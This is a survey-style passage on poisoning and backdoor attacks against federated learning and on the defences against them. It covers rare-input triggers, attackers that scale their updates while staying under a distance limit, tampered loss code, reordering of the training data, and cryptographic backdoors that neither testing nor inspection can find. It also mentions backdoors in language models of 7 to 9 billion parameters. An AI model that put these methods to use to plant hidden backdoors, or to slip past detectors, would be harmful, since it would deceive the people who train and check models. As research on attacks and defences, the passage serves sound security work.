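FLDetector checks each participant's updates against its own past behaviour. According to *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), the server uses earlier models to predict each participant's update, and flags a participant if its updates differ greatly from the predictions over several rounds.

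The one-parameter model from the beginning shows why prediction is possible. On the example with x = 2 and y = 6, the gradient is −16 when w is 1 and −12 when w is 1.5. It rises by 4 each time w increases by 0.5, so it should be −8 when w reaches 2. A participant that reports +20 instead stands out even if nobody else has similar data. Real updates are harder to predict because participants train on random batches and take several steps at a time. An attacker who always pushes in the same direction, like Cao and Gong's fake participants, may also be fairly predictable.

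*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious participants when participants held different kinds of data. The paper proposes identifying them after the attack, starting from an input that the finished model misclassifies. This method identified the attackers almost perfectly in all the paper's experiments, but a simpler version that used only the misclassified input wrongly flagged more than 10% of honest participants on CIFAR-10. The method also requires that someone first notice the misclassification and that the server have records from earlier rounds.

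### Tests of behaviour

A server can also check each participant's model by running it on test inputs. Bhagoji and colleagues showed that a simple accuracy test exposes crude attacks, but that an attacker who also trains on ordinary data can pass it. *Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense* (2024) instead uses the model's confidence in its answers, and reports better accuracy than earlier defences even when 75% of participants are malicious.

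In RepGuard, a method by Tusar and Sazid, the server compares each participant's model with one it trained itself on trusted data. The comparison covers the models' internal responses, output scores and accuracy on the trusted examples. The server keeps the participants with the highest combined scores and mixes in its own update.

These tests can miss a backdoor because the test inputs don't contain the trigger. When Tusar and Sazid gave the server the attacker's exact trigger to test with, the backdoor's success rate fell from 49% to 12%, with no loss in ordinary performance. They argue that earlier methods of this kind reduced the backdoor's success rate to near zero only because the defender knew the trigger, which a real defender usually doesn't.

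### Backdoors on rare natural inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, designed backdoors that a test set would be very unlikely to reveal. Their triggers are natural inputs that do occur, but with a probability below some small number p. They chose these five:

| What the model does | Rare inputs | Answer the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts CIFAR-10 pictures | Southwest Airlines planes | "Truck" |
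| Reads handwritten digits | 7s from old Swedish church records | "1" |
| Sorts ImageNet photographs | People in traditional Cretan dress | An unrelated label |
| Judges the mood of tweets | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "Negative" |
| Predicts the next word on Reddit | Sentences about Athens | A word that makes the sentence negative |

In the simplest attack, the malicious participant trained normally on a mixture of ordinary examples and mislabelled rare ones. In a stronger version, it also controlled the training process and regularly moved its model back to within a fixed distance of the shared one. It could then scale up its update, as in model replacement, as long as the update stayed within that distance.

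Wang and colleagues tested the attacks on pictures, digits and tweets, attacking once every ten rounds. The versions that controlled the distance got past clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median and a little added noise, though the attacker had to tune the distance to each defence. Krum strengthened the attack when it selected the malicious update. The simplest attack worked against clipping and the geometric median, but Krum and Multi-Krum stopped it on pictures.

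Rejecting unusual updates also harmed honest participants. In one experiment, ten honest participants held correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected their updates. Multi-Krum selected them only occasionally, when several were present in the same round. In another experiment, one honest participant had 588 extra pictures of planes from a different airline. Krum rejected both the attacker's updates and this participant's, and the model did badly on that airline's planes. Without a defence, the model learned to recognise those planes but also learned the backdoor. Adding noise also lowered accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes more than on planes in general.

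### What the hardness theorems assume

Wang and colleagues also proved three results about why backdoors are hard to rule out. One concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberate change that makes a model err. Suppose such changes exist for each of m rare inputs. Under certain conditions, an attacker can then alter the weights of one layer so that the model gives the wrong answers on the unchanged rare inputs, while its answers on a given set of ordinary examples stay the same. The altered layer responds to each rare input as the original layer responds to its adversarial version. The weights have to change by at most

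ε × √m / ρ

where ε limits the change to each input and ρ measures how distinct the layer's responses to different examples are. If ε is 0.1, m is 100 and ρ is 2, the limit is 0.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which is itself an unsolved problem.

The proof covers only fully connected networks with limited weights, and it requires that no example's response in the chosen layer be a weighted sum of the others. The layer must therefore be at least as wide as the total number of examples, or more than 50,000 for the CIFAR-10 training set. A layer that wide can produce any chosen output for every example, whether or not adversarial examples exist. Adversarial examples only keep the necessary change small. The theorem also doesn't show that one participant could cause this change when updates are averaged.

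The second result is that checking whether a network gives the correct answer on every possible input is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method always works. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Wang and colleagues turn the formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere unless such a choice exists. A method that could always tell whether this network outputs zero everywhere could therefore solve 3-SAT. But this result applies to the worst case, and a particular planted backdoor may be much easier to find.

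The third result describes two networks that differ only in a tiny region of inputs. Outside it, their outputs and gradients are identical, so following gradients there doesn't help a search find the region. The printed proof mistakenly places the region where the average of n input values is at least 1/2, which includes half of all uniformly distributed inputs. Raising the threshold to 3/4 repairs the proof, because the probability that such an input falls in the region is then at most e^(−n/8), or less than 1 in 10⁵⁴ for 1,000 input values. However, real data are not uniform, and a defender who guessed the construction could find the difference by setting every input value to 1.

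All three results concern the finished model. A server that receives separate updates has more information, so the results don't rule out detection during training. Cryptographic backdoors are harder to find by inspecting a finished model, but the attacker must control the training to plant them.

### Secure aggregation

Most of these methods require the server to see each participant's update, which can reveal private data. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts.

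Suppose A, B and C have the updates 0.10, 0.12 and 9.1. A and B share the number 5, A and C share −3, and B and C share 7. The first participant in each pair adds the number:

| Participant | Update | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 + 5 − 3 = 2.10 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.12 − 5 + 7 = 2.12 |
| C | 9.1 | 9.1 + 3 − 7 = 5.1 |
| Sum | 9.32 | 9.32 |

The server gets the correct sum, but it can't tell that C sent nearly all of it. Real protocols use numbers from a range so large that the masked values reveal nothing about the originals. FoolsGold and FLTrust can't work on masked values. Fung and colleagues explicitly assume that participants don't use secure aggregation.

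The server can still test the shared model or add noise to it, but neither identifies the attacker. It could also run secure aggregation separately in small groups and compare the groups' sums. This reveals more about each participant, and one malicious update corrupts its whole group's sum, as in bucketing.

Sun and colleagues left open how participants could prove that a hidden update is short enough. *RoFL* (2021) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing else about the update. The proofs stop an attacker from sending an update of length 9.1 when the limit is 0.2, but they don't show that an update came from honest training. An attacker can still deliberately stay within the limit, as Wang and colleagues' attackers do.

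Nguyen and colleagues also developed a version of FLAME that uses secure multi-party computation, in which several computers run the defence jointly without any of them having access to an individual update. This version still filters updates, but it needs more computation and relies on the computers not combining their data.

*Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, also lists methods for authenticating updates and for verifying that the server combined them correctly. These help when the server is dishonest, or when investigators later need to know who sent which update. The survey finds that no existing framework provides privacy, robustness and accountability together, and that many methods scale poorly.

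### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the much harder ImageNet. Researchers almost never tested defences against attackers who knew about them. In the review's own experiments, results varied widely with the dataset, model and attack, and several defences did much worse than their inventors had reported. Most of these defences inspect training data or finished models rather than federated updates, so the review is only indirect evidence about the methods described here.

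*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* found a similar weakness in federated detectors. The detectors often flagged honest participants as malicious, especially when some attackers were trying to ruin the model and others were trying to make it give a specific wrong answer.

Abed and colleagues report progress in reducing false accusations. In their system, small committees compare the length of each layer's update and the update's overall direction with those of other updates they already hold. They need both checks because reversing an update changes its direction but not its length, while random noise can make it longer. On medical images divided unevenly among participants, the share of accusations that were correct was 106% higher than under the best existing framework. This increase is relative, so it could mean a rise from 20% to about 41%, which would leave most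 accusations wrong.

Tusar and Sazid also tested FLTrust and RepGuard on their network intrusion detectors. The trigger added a fixed amount to some of the traffic measurements, and the attacker wanted the model to classify the altered traffic as harmless. With a large trigger, the backdoor's success rates were:

| Dataset | No defence | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 95% | 93% | 97% |
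| NF-ToN-IoT | 33% | about 100% | about 100% |
| NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 | 99.9% | 59% | 57% |

Tusar and Sazid attribute the 33% to a poor classifier, so it is not a sign of safety. On the first dataset, FLTrust raised the model's average score across traffic types from 0.30 to 0.63, and RepGuard raised it to 0.68, but the backdoor worked about as well as before. An operator who judged the defences by ordinary performance would have thought they worked.

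The success rate depended heavily on the size of the trigger. With a trigger a tenth as large, the success rate on the first dataset was 40% without a defence, 23% with FLTrust and 10% with RepGuard. With a trigger four times larger than that, it was close to 100% in all three cases. The FLTrust rates are far above the 3% or less that Cao and colleagues reported, possibly because their attacker relied on scaling up the update, which FLTrust undoes.

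An attacker who imitated honest models' internal responses did no better against RepGuard than one who didn't, perhaps because the imitation interfered with learning the backdoor. The results varied widely between runs. One version of RepGuard appeared to stop significantly more backdoors than FLTrust after three runs on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after six.

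## Is altering gradients more powerful than altering data?

An attacker who can send any gradient can compute and send the one that altered data would produce, so gradient attacks can do at least as much harm as data poisoning. Whether they can do more is harder to settle. The answer matters because far more people can alter data than can alter gradients. Anyone who posts pictures or text online may have their posts included in a training set, while altering a gradient requires control of a participant, a server or the training code.

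### Which gradients data can produce

In the one-parameter model from the beginning, an attacker could produce any gradient by relabelling a single example. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) showed that this holds for squared-error regression with any number of parameters, as long as the attacker can choose any inputs and labels.

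Logistic regression, which estimates the probability of one of two answers, behaves differently. With one parameter w, the gradient on an example with input x and the label "yes" is

−x / (1 + e^(wx))

If w is 1, this gradient never falls below about −0.28, which it reaches when x is about 1.28. A larger x doesn't help, because the model is then already confident of the right answer and the correction shrinks faster than x grows. Examples labelled "no" have the same limit, whereas an attacker who alters gradients directly could send −1,000.

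Because of this limit, the attacker needs a minimum amount of poisoned data. For training to settle at w = 1, the poisoned gradients there must cancel the clean ones. If the clean examples have an average gradient of 0.14 at that point, the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every two clean ones. Lu and colleagues derived a similar minimum for neural networks, though reaching it may not be enough for the attack to succeed.

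They also measured how closely poisoned data can match the effect of changing a model's parameters directly. They first overwrote the parameters of trained image classifiers to make them less accurate, then searched for training pictures that would lead to the same parameters. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, overwriting the parameters lowered accuracy by 21.7 percentage points. Adding poisoned pictures equal to 3% of the clean ones lowered it by 13.7 points. Lowering it by 20.0 points took 1.29 poisoned pictures for every clean one.

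### The equivalence theorem

Under certain conditions, data can do everything that a gradient attack can. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved this for personalised federated learning, in which each participant has its own local model and a shared model links them. Training minimises

(sum of each local model's loss on its own data) + λ × (sum of |ρ − θₙ|²)

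Here ρ is the shared model, θₙ is participant n's local model, and λ sets how closely the two must agree. Each participant sends the server the gradient 2λ(ρ − θₙ), so its data affect the shared model only through its local model. The theorem has four main conditions:

- Every participant's loss is convex.
- The server's learning rate stays constant.
- The malicious gradients settle on a fixed vector, and the shared model settles too.
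- A participant who supplies enough data generated by some model ends up with a local model very close to that one, whatever the others do.

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression can meet the last condition, the statistical guarantee. When the conditions hold, if a gradient attack can bring the shared model to a chosen target, some dataset can bring it arbitrarily close to that target.

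Suppose nine honest participants have so much data following the rule y = 3x that their local models stay at 3. If λ is ½, each participant sends ρ − θₙ. An attacker who wants the shared model to end up at −3 can construct the dataset as follows:

1. It works out the gradient it would have to send. At ρ = −3, each honest participant sends −6, or −54 in total, so the attacker needs +54 to hold the model there.
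2. It finds the local model that would honestly produce this gradient. Since −3 − θ must be 54, θ is −57.
3. It labels many inputs according to y = −57x and then follows the training procedure correctly.

The shared model ends up at −3, the average of nine 3s and one −57. This is the attack from Blanchard and colleagues' lemma, carried out through data.

The required data can look very odd. In linear regression, a single example is enough, but its input grows in proportion to the number of participants and its label with the square of that number. Farhadkhani and colleagues accept that basic outlier detection could flag such an example. The attacker could instead use many examples of ordinary size, but the number needed also grows with the square of the number of participants, so 1,000 participants could require something like a million examples.

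In a test on handwritten digits, ten honest participants held 6,000 examples each, and an attacker wanted the model to read every digit as the next one up. The attacker succeeded with 2,000 examples, or 3.3% of the honest total. The attacker's images contained pixel values that no real image can have, and a version of the attack with valid pixels needed far more examples. Replacing the squared distance |ρ − θₙ|² with the plain distance |ρ − θₙ| stopped the gradient version of the attack, because the plain distance limits the length of each participant's gradient to λ.

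The theorem doesn't extend to whole neural networks. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the network's outputs, so even unlimited data can't identify a single set of parameters. The theorem does apply to the last layer if the other layers stay fixed, but the attacker must then find inputs that produce the chosen activations in the layer before it. Boudou and colleagues also point out that the proof covers ordinary averaging rather than robust aggregation.

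Farhadkhani and colleagues presented the theorem as a reply to Shejwalkar and colleagues, who had argued that gradient attacks are unrealistic in most deployed systems. The theorem weakens the argument that an attacker needs full control of a device, since altered data may be enough. But it only shows that a suitable dataset exists, not how many participants an attacker can realistically control or how much strange data the attacker can submit unnoticed.

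### Gradient matching

With a neural network, an attacker can search for data that produce roughly the right gradient. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) wanted newly trained models to misclassify one chosen picture, for example an otter as a dog. Adding the otter to the training set with the label "dog" would work, but anyone checking the labels might notice. They instead used a method called gradient matching, making slight changes to genuine dog pictures so that training on these would push the parameters in the same direction as training on the mislabelled otter would.

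Let a be the gradient of the loss on the otter labelled "dog", and p the sum of the gradients from the altered dog pictures. The attacker adjusts the pixels to minimise 1 − cos(a, p), where cos is the similarity measure that FoolsGold uses. The expression is zero when the two vectors point the same way. If a is (3, 4) and p is (0.4, 0.3), it is 0.04, even though p is only a tenth as long as a. Geiping and colleagues matched only the direction because gradient lengths vary too much during training for one set of pictures to match them throughout.

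As with the backdoors that honest training reinforces, ordinary training teaches the model the wrong answer as long as its gradient has a positive dot product with a and the steps are small enough. The attacker can't guarantee a positive dot product, because it prepares the pictures using one finished model while the victim starts from new random parameters. But in a test on CIFAR-10, the alignment stayed positive on average throughout training with the altered pictures, and turned negative without them.

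Changing 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, by at most 16 of 256 brightness levels, caused the attacker's chosen error in 90% of tests with ResNet-18. On ImageNet, which has over a million training pictures, changing 0.05% of them by at most eight levels worked 80% of the time. The attack was less reliable when the attacker prepared the pictures on a different kind of network from the one being attacked. In a benchmark with smaller changes to CIFAR-10, pictures prepared on ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against ResNet-18 but only 8% against VGG11. Preparing the pictures on several kinds of network at once raised the rate for VGG11 to 35%.

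Filtering out unusual pictures hardly helped, because the model represented altered pictures much like clean ones. Using differential privacy to get the attack's success rate below 15% reduced ordinary accuracy by more than 20%.

These experiments show that someone who alters a tiny part of the data once, before training, can plant a targeted error in a neural network, but they didn't include a direct gradient attack for comparison. Gradient matching is much less effective at lowering a model's overall accuracy. When Lu and colleagues adapted it for that purpose, adding poisoned pictures equal to 3% of the clean ones lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 6.0 points.

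### Recomputing the data at every step

A gradient attacker can respond to the model at every step, while most data poisoners must choose their data before training begins. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) removed this difference by letting the data poisoner create new pictures at every step. The attacker knew the model's current parameters and the training method. It couldn't see the honest examples in the batch, so it estimated their gradients from a separate set of similar pictures.

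At each step, the attacker computed a malicious gradient, such as the small shift from *A Little Is Enough*, then searched for pictures whose own gradients matched it as closely as possible and added them to the batch. This search, called gradient inversion, comes from privacy attacks that reconstruct someone's private examples from their gradients. A privacy attack always has a solution because real examples produced the gradient, but a malicious gradient may not correspond to any picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, while a gradient for the main network in these tests had 1.6 million, one for each parameter.

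The table compares the two versions of the small-shift attack when malicious gradients or pictures made up 1% of each batch. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy. Adam is a widely used training method that rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients.

| Training method | Malicious gradients | Pictures imitating them |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | Accuracy of about 10% | 3 of 4 runs diverged |
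| Adam | Accuracy of about 10% | Accuracy of 66.3%, compared with 67.1% without an attack |

Under Adam, the pictures mainly delayed training. The model needed six passes through the data instead of four to reach its best accuracy. When 20% of the batch consisted of pictures imitating a different attack, which tries to reverse the honest gradient, the model needed 34 passes and reached only 61.2% accuracy. Even with Adam, small vision transformers, another type of image classifier, became useless under two of the attacks when the malicious share was high enough.

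The attack's effect also depended on which gradient the poisoned pictures imitated. At 1% poisoning, only the small shift made plain gradient descent diverge, while the other two attacks slowed it slightly at most. Multi-Krum, set to tolerate 10% malicious gradients, accepted about nine in ten of the small-shift pictures when they made up 5% of the batch, and the model lost much of its accuracy. Requiring every poisoned picture to resemble a real one weakened the attack.

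Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as the first data poisoning attack to reduce a neural network to random guessing, but conclude that it is less reliable than sending the gradients directly. With only four runs per setting, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference under Adam is too large to be chance. The attacker also has to see the model during training and replace the pictures after every step, which someone who slips pictures into a public dataset can't do.

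### Equal limits on training error

If attackers can only alter data, a server might seem to waste effort by defending against arbitrary gradients. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, proved that in one important respect it doesn't. They calculated the smallest error that any method based on gradients can guarantee under data poisoning. They then showed that the trimmed mean, combined with momentum, achieves the same error against Byzantine participants, up to a constant factor:

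(f/n) × ζ² / μ

Here ζ² limits how far honest gradients lie from their average, and μ measures how steeply the loss rises from its minimum. The loss doesn't have to be convex, but its gradient can be zero only where the loss is lowest, a condition that neural networks don't generally meet.

Data poisoning already does so much harm here because it can make malicious participants indistinguishable from honest ones. In the earlier example, where four of 20 participants favoured the value 1, malicious participants need only data that favour 1 to create this ambiguity, and they can compute every gradient honestly.

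When honest participants have very different data, a given share of poisoned examples does more harm if they are all held by a few participants with no clean data than if they are spread across every participant. When they are spread out, the error depends on the variation within each participant's data, and differences between participants don't increase it.

### Sensitivity to a single example

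The result about training error concerns how well the model fits the honest participants' data. Boudou and colleagues found a difference in how well it performs on new data. They measured stability, which depends on how much the finished model's loss on any input can change when one honest participant replaces one training example. If that change is always small, the model can't do much worse on new data than on its training data.

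They analysed SMEA, the rule that averages the n − f updates with the smallest maximum variance. For convex losses, malicious participants increase the sensitivity to one example by an amount proportional to

data poisoning: f / (n − f)

Byzantine participants: at least √(f / (n − 2f)), if f is at least n/3

| Malicious participants out of 30 | Data poisoning | Byzantine participants |
|---|---|---|
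| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 14 | 0.88 | 2.65 |

These values leave out constant factors, so the first row doesn't mean that the Byzantine attack is exactly twice as harmful. The trend down the table is more informative, because the Byzantine values rise much faster as f approaches one half.

The proof uses a model with one parameter, w, whose loss on an example z is z × w. The gradient is therefore z, which must lie between −1 and 1. Suppose 10 of 30 participants are malicious, 10 honest ones send +1 and the other 10 send −1. The honest updates have a variance of 1. If all the attackers send +2, they and the honest participants who sent +1 form a group of 20 with a variance of 0.25. SMEA selects this group and returns its mean, 1.5, which is larger than any honest gradient.

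Suppose one honest participant at +1 replaces one of its examples with 0, so its average gradient drops slightly. The attackers notice this and send an enormous number instead. SMEA rejects their updates and averages the 20 honest ones, which gives almost zero. Replacing a single example has therefore changed every step by about 1.5, and the difference between the two models grows with each step.

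Data poisoners can't send +2, because no example has a gradient above 1, and they can't react during training, because they chose their data beforehand. They can still make SMEA switch between groups of updates. Suppose two honest participants send 0 and −1 and one data poisoner sends 0.99. SMEA averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99, and returns about 0.5. If changing one example moves the first participant's update from 0 to −0.1, the closest pair becomes −0.1 and −1, and SMEA returns −0.55. In general, such a switch replaces at most f of the n − f selected updates, which explains the fraction f/(n − f).

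For this kind of model, Boudou and colleagues also constructed data for which the gap between training loss and loss on new data is exactly proportional to this sensitivity, so the Byzantine attack causes a larger gap than any data poisoning can. When fewer than a third of participants are malicious, the lower limits they proved for the two kinds of attack differ only by a constant factor. In a simulation with 15 participants, Byzantine attacks did more harm even with few attackers, but whether the difference there is more than a constant factor is still unknown.

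The proof describes a worst case in which attackers see every honest update and watch for a change in one particular example, which a real attacker would have little reason to do. Earlier experiments also found lower test accuracy under gradient attacks than under data poisoning, but they mostly compared sophisticated gradient attacks with simple poisoning, such as swapped labels.

### Why the answers differ

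| Work | What the attacker wants | When it chooses its data | Type of model | Are gradient attacks stronger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022 | A chosen final model | Before training | Convex | No, if the attacker can supply enough data |
| Geiping and colleagues | One wrong answer | Before training | Neural network | Not compared, but data poisoning often succeeds |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | A useless model | At every step | Neural network | Yes, especially under Adam |
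| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024 | A high training error | Before training | No false low points | No, up to a constant factor |
| Boudou and colleagues | High sensitivity to one example | Before training | Convex | Yes, if at least a third are malicious |

The attacker's goal explains much of the difference between the results for neural networks. To make a model misclassify one picture of an otter, a small but consistent influence on the gradients is enough, because the honest examples hardly counteract it. An attacker who wants to ruin the model has to overcome the honest gradients at every step, and altered images can't always produce a gradient that does so.

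The equivalence theorem and the stability result both concern convex losses and data chosen before training, but they can both hold because they make different assumptions about the attacker. In the theorem, the attacker can fit its dataset to the honest participants' exact data. In the stability proof, the data poisoner must keep the same dataset when one honest example changes, whereas a Byzantine participant can respond to the change. The stability result also assumes a limit on the gradient of every example, while the theorem allows examples as extreme as the attacker needs.

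One of the two results about robust rules measures training error, and the other measures sensitivity to one example. Training error depends on how accurately the server estimates the right direction at each step, and false data can mislead the server about as badly as false gradients. Sensitivity depends on whether attackers can react to the example. Boudou and colleagues note that the 2024 analysis assumes honest participants draw new examples at every step, in which case the two kinds of attack also lead to similar errors on new data, but that a gap appears when participants reuse a fixed training set.

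Boudou and colleagues recommend using cryptography to remove the extra freedom an attacker gains by altering gradients. Each participant would commit to a dataset before training, then attach a zero-knowledge proof that its updates were computed from that dataset. This would also prevent an attacker from making new pictures at every step, as happens in the experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues. It would not stop the attack by Geiping and colleagues, which works through correctly computed gradients from altered pictures.

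## Tampering by insiders and by training software

The proofs that Boudou and colleagues recommend offer no protection if someone has altered the training program itself.

A company that trains a model on its own machines usually installs the same software on all of them. Suppose ten machines should each report an update of about 0.10, but a change in the shared code reverses the sign, so all ten send about −0.10. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and SMEA then all return about −0.10. These rules rely on an honest majority, and here there isn't one. Statistical detection fails too, because no update stands out. A reference update like the one in FLTrust would be just as wrong if the server computed it with the same altered code.

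### Altered loss code

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) studies an attacker who can change only the code that computes the loss, for instance by contributing to an open-source library. The attack is "blind" because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model.

The altered code computes the normal loss on each batch. It then makes copies of the inputs, adds the trigger, gives them the labels the attacker wants and computes a second loss on these copies. Finally, it returns a weighted sum:

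loss = α₀ × ordinary loss + α₁ × backdoor loss + α₂ × evasion loss

The optional evasion loss trains the model to appear normal when tested by a particular defence. The rest of the program is unchanged, so it still computes gradients correctly, but for the tampered loss.

The attacker can't tune the weights in advance without knowing the data or the model, so the code computes them during training. The weights add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. Suppose the ordinary gradient is (1, 0) and the backdoor gradient is (−1, 2). Equal weights would give (0, 1), which teaches the backdoor but doesn't improve the ordinary task. The shortest combination is (0.5, 0.5), with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Its dot product with each gradient is 0.5, so a small step lowers both losses equally.

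Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used this method to plant backdoors in ImageNet classifiers, triggered by a single pixel or by a physical object in the scene. They also made a face-counting model secretly recognise particular people, and made a review classifier label every review containing a certain name as positive. The attack got past defences that alter inputs to find triggers, look for odd behaviour in the model, or limit the influence of outliers during training.

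Ordinary software tests would probably have missed the change. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at the three most popular code collections for PyTorch, a widely used training framework, and found that the tests checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. Such a test might confirm that the code returns a single number, which it would also do with a false loss. Testing the value is harder because results on graphics processors (GPUs) vary slightly from run to run.

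The attack leaves traces because its extra loss requires extra passes through the model. These passes slow training, although the attacker can reduce the delay by reusing the weights or waiting until the model has nearly finished learning. They also change the computational graph, the record of operations that the program uses to calculate gradients. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore propose trusted computational graphs, where the developer approves the expected graph beforehand and compares the actual one with it. This works only if the attacker can't also alter the code that makes the comparison. Monitoring the loss can't replace this check, because a normal reported loss does not prove that the gradients are untouched, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*.

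### Changing only the order of the examples

An attacker can also do harm by changing only the order of the training examples, even if the loss code, gradients and data are all correct. Suppose a one-parameter model starts at w = 1 and has 20 training examples, all with x = 1. Ten have the label 0 and ten have the label 2, so the best value of w is 1. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, each example moves w a fifth of the way towards its label. If the labels alternate, w stays between 0.8 and about 1.1. If all the 0s come first, w falls to 0.11 and then rises to 1.80. If all the 2s come first, it ends at 0.20.

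Order matters because each step starts where the previous one ended. For two batches, the result is approximately

new w = w − η(g₁ + g₂) + η² × h₂ × g₁

where g₁ and g₂ are the batches' gradients at the starting point, and h₂ measures how fast the second batch's gradient changes as w changes. Only the last term depends on the order. In the example, one 0 followed by one 2 gives 1.04, and the reverse gives 0.96. The term is small, but an attacker can exploit it throughout training.

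Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, manipulated training by reordering the data, without access to the model. Their attack code could sit in the operating system, the disk, the storage system or the software that picks random examples. During the first pass through the data, the code trains a small substitute model on the same batches. It then sorts the data by the substitute's loss, for example from easy to hard.

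The table shows test accuracy at the best point of each run. The ranges cover four ways of ordering the data.

| Dataset | No attack | Whole batches reordered | Examples moved between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AGNews (news articles by topic) | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

Reordering whole batches did no real harm on the news articles. Moving examples between batches did far more harm, because a batch of only easy or only hard examples represents the data badly. On the pictures, the accuracies in the last column are from the first pass, before the attack started. Once it started, the models did little better than guessing.

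To plant a backdoor, the attacker computes the gradient that pictures containing the trigger would produce, then searches the training set for genuine, correctly labelled pictures with a similar combined gradient. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the backdoor succeeded 91% of the time when the attacker could search using the model itself and 68% of the time with only a substitute model, compared with 99% for ordinary data poisoning. The first two rates varied by 13 and 19 percentage points.

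Inspecting the dataset cannot reveal this attack, because every picture and label in it is correct. A developer could instead choose the seed, the starting number from which a program generates its random choices, and check that the batches arrived in the order that seed produces.

### Backdoors that testing or inspection can't reveal

Training also uses random numbers to set the model's initial parameters. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that control over randomness can be enough to hide a backdoor from anyone who examines the finished model.

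Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

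The meaning of "undetectable" depends on whether the bank can only test the model on inputs of its choice (black-box access) or can also inspect its parameters (white-box access). Goldwasser and colleagues have a construction for each case.

The first construction uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component to the finished model. This component checks whether certain unimportant digits of the input form a valid signature. If they do, the model gives the company's answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. Seeing doctored applications doesn't help anyone make new ones. If only one 64-bit code were valid for each application, a tester who tried a billion random codes per second would need about 585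 years on average to find it. However, someone who inspects the model's parameters may find the component that checks signatures.

The second construction also withstands inspection, but only for certain simple models. One such model uses random Fourier features, a method that draws many random waves across the space of inputs and learns only how much weight to give each wave. The company runs this method faithfully on the correct data, but draws the waves so that moving an input by a secret vector shifts every wave by about half a wavelength. This reverses the sign of each wave's value, and therefore of the score. For example, if two waves have values of 0.8 and −0.3 and weights of 2 and 1, the shift changes the score from 1.3 to −1.3. The bank can read every number in the model and still not tell that the waves share this secret vector.

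| | Signature backdoor | Backdoor in the random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Random Fourier features, and networks with one hidden layer and random initial weights |
| Can testing reveal it? | No | No |
| Can inspection reveal it? | Possibly | No |
| Cryptographic assumption | Nobody can forge the signatures | Certain problems about high-dimensional grids (lattices) are hard, or, for the networks, finding a hidden cluster in a random graph is hard |
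| Does it survive further training? | Yes, in a version built for this | Left open |

Neither assumption has a proof, but much of modern cryptography relies on similar ones. The more serious limitation is that the second theorem doesn't cover large language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether other popular training methods allow the same trick.

Poisoned labels can't achieve this kind of secrecy, according to a theorem in Kaneko (2026), *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. A defender with as many labelled examples as the model was trained on can run the same training, and so can learn any secret trigger condition that the model can learn from them. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction became more successful together when the trigger depended on one secret position in the input,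 and both stayed at chance when it depended on a hard cryptographic problem. The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative triggered inputs, which may be the hardest part in practice. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who controls the random numbers or the weights, as someone who can alter the training code does.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to neutralise a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) develops methods for doing this, inspired by random self-reducibility, the property that the answer to any question can be worked out from the answers to random ones.

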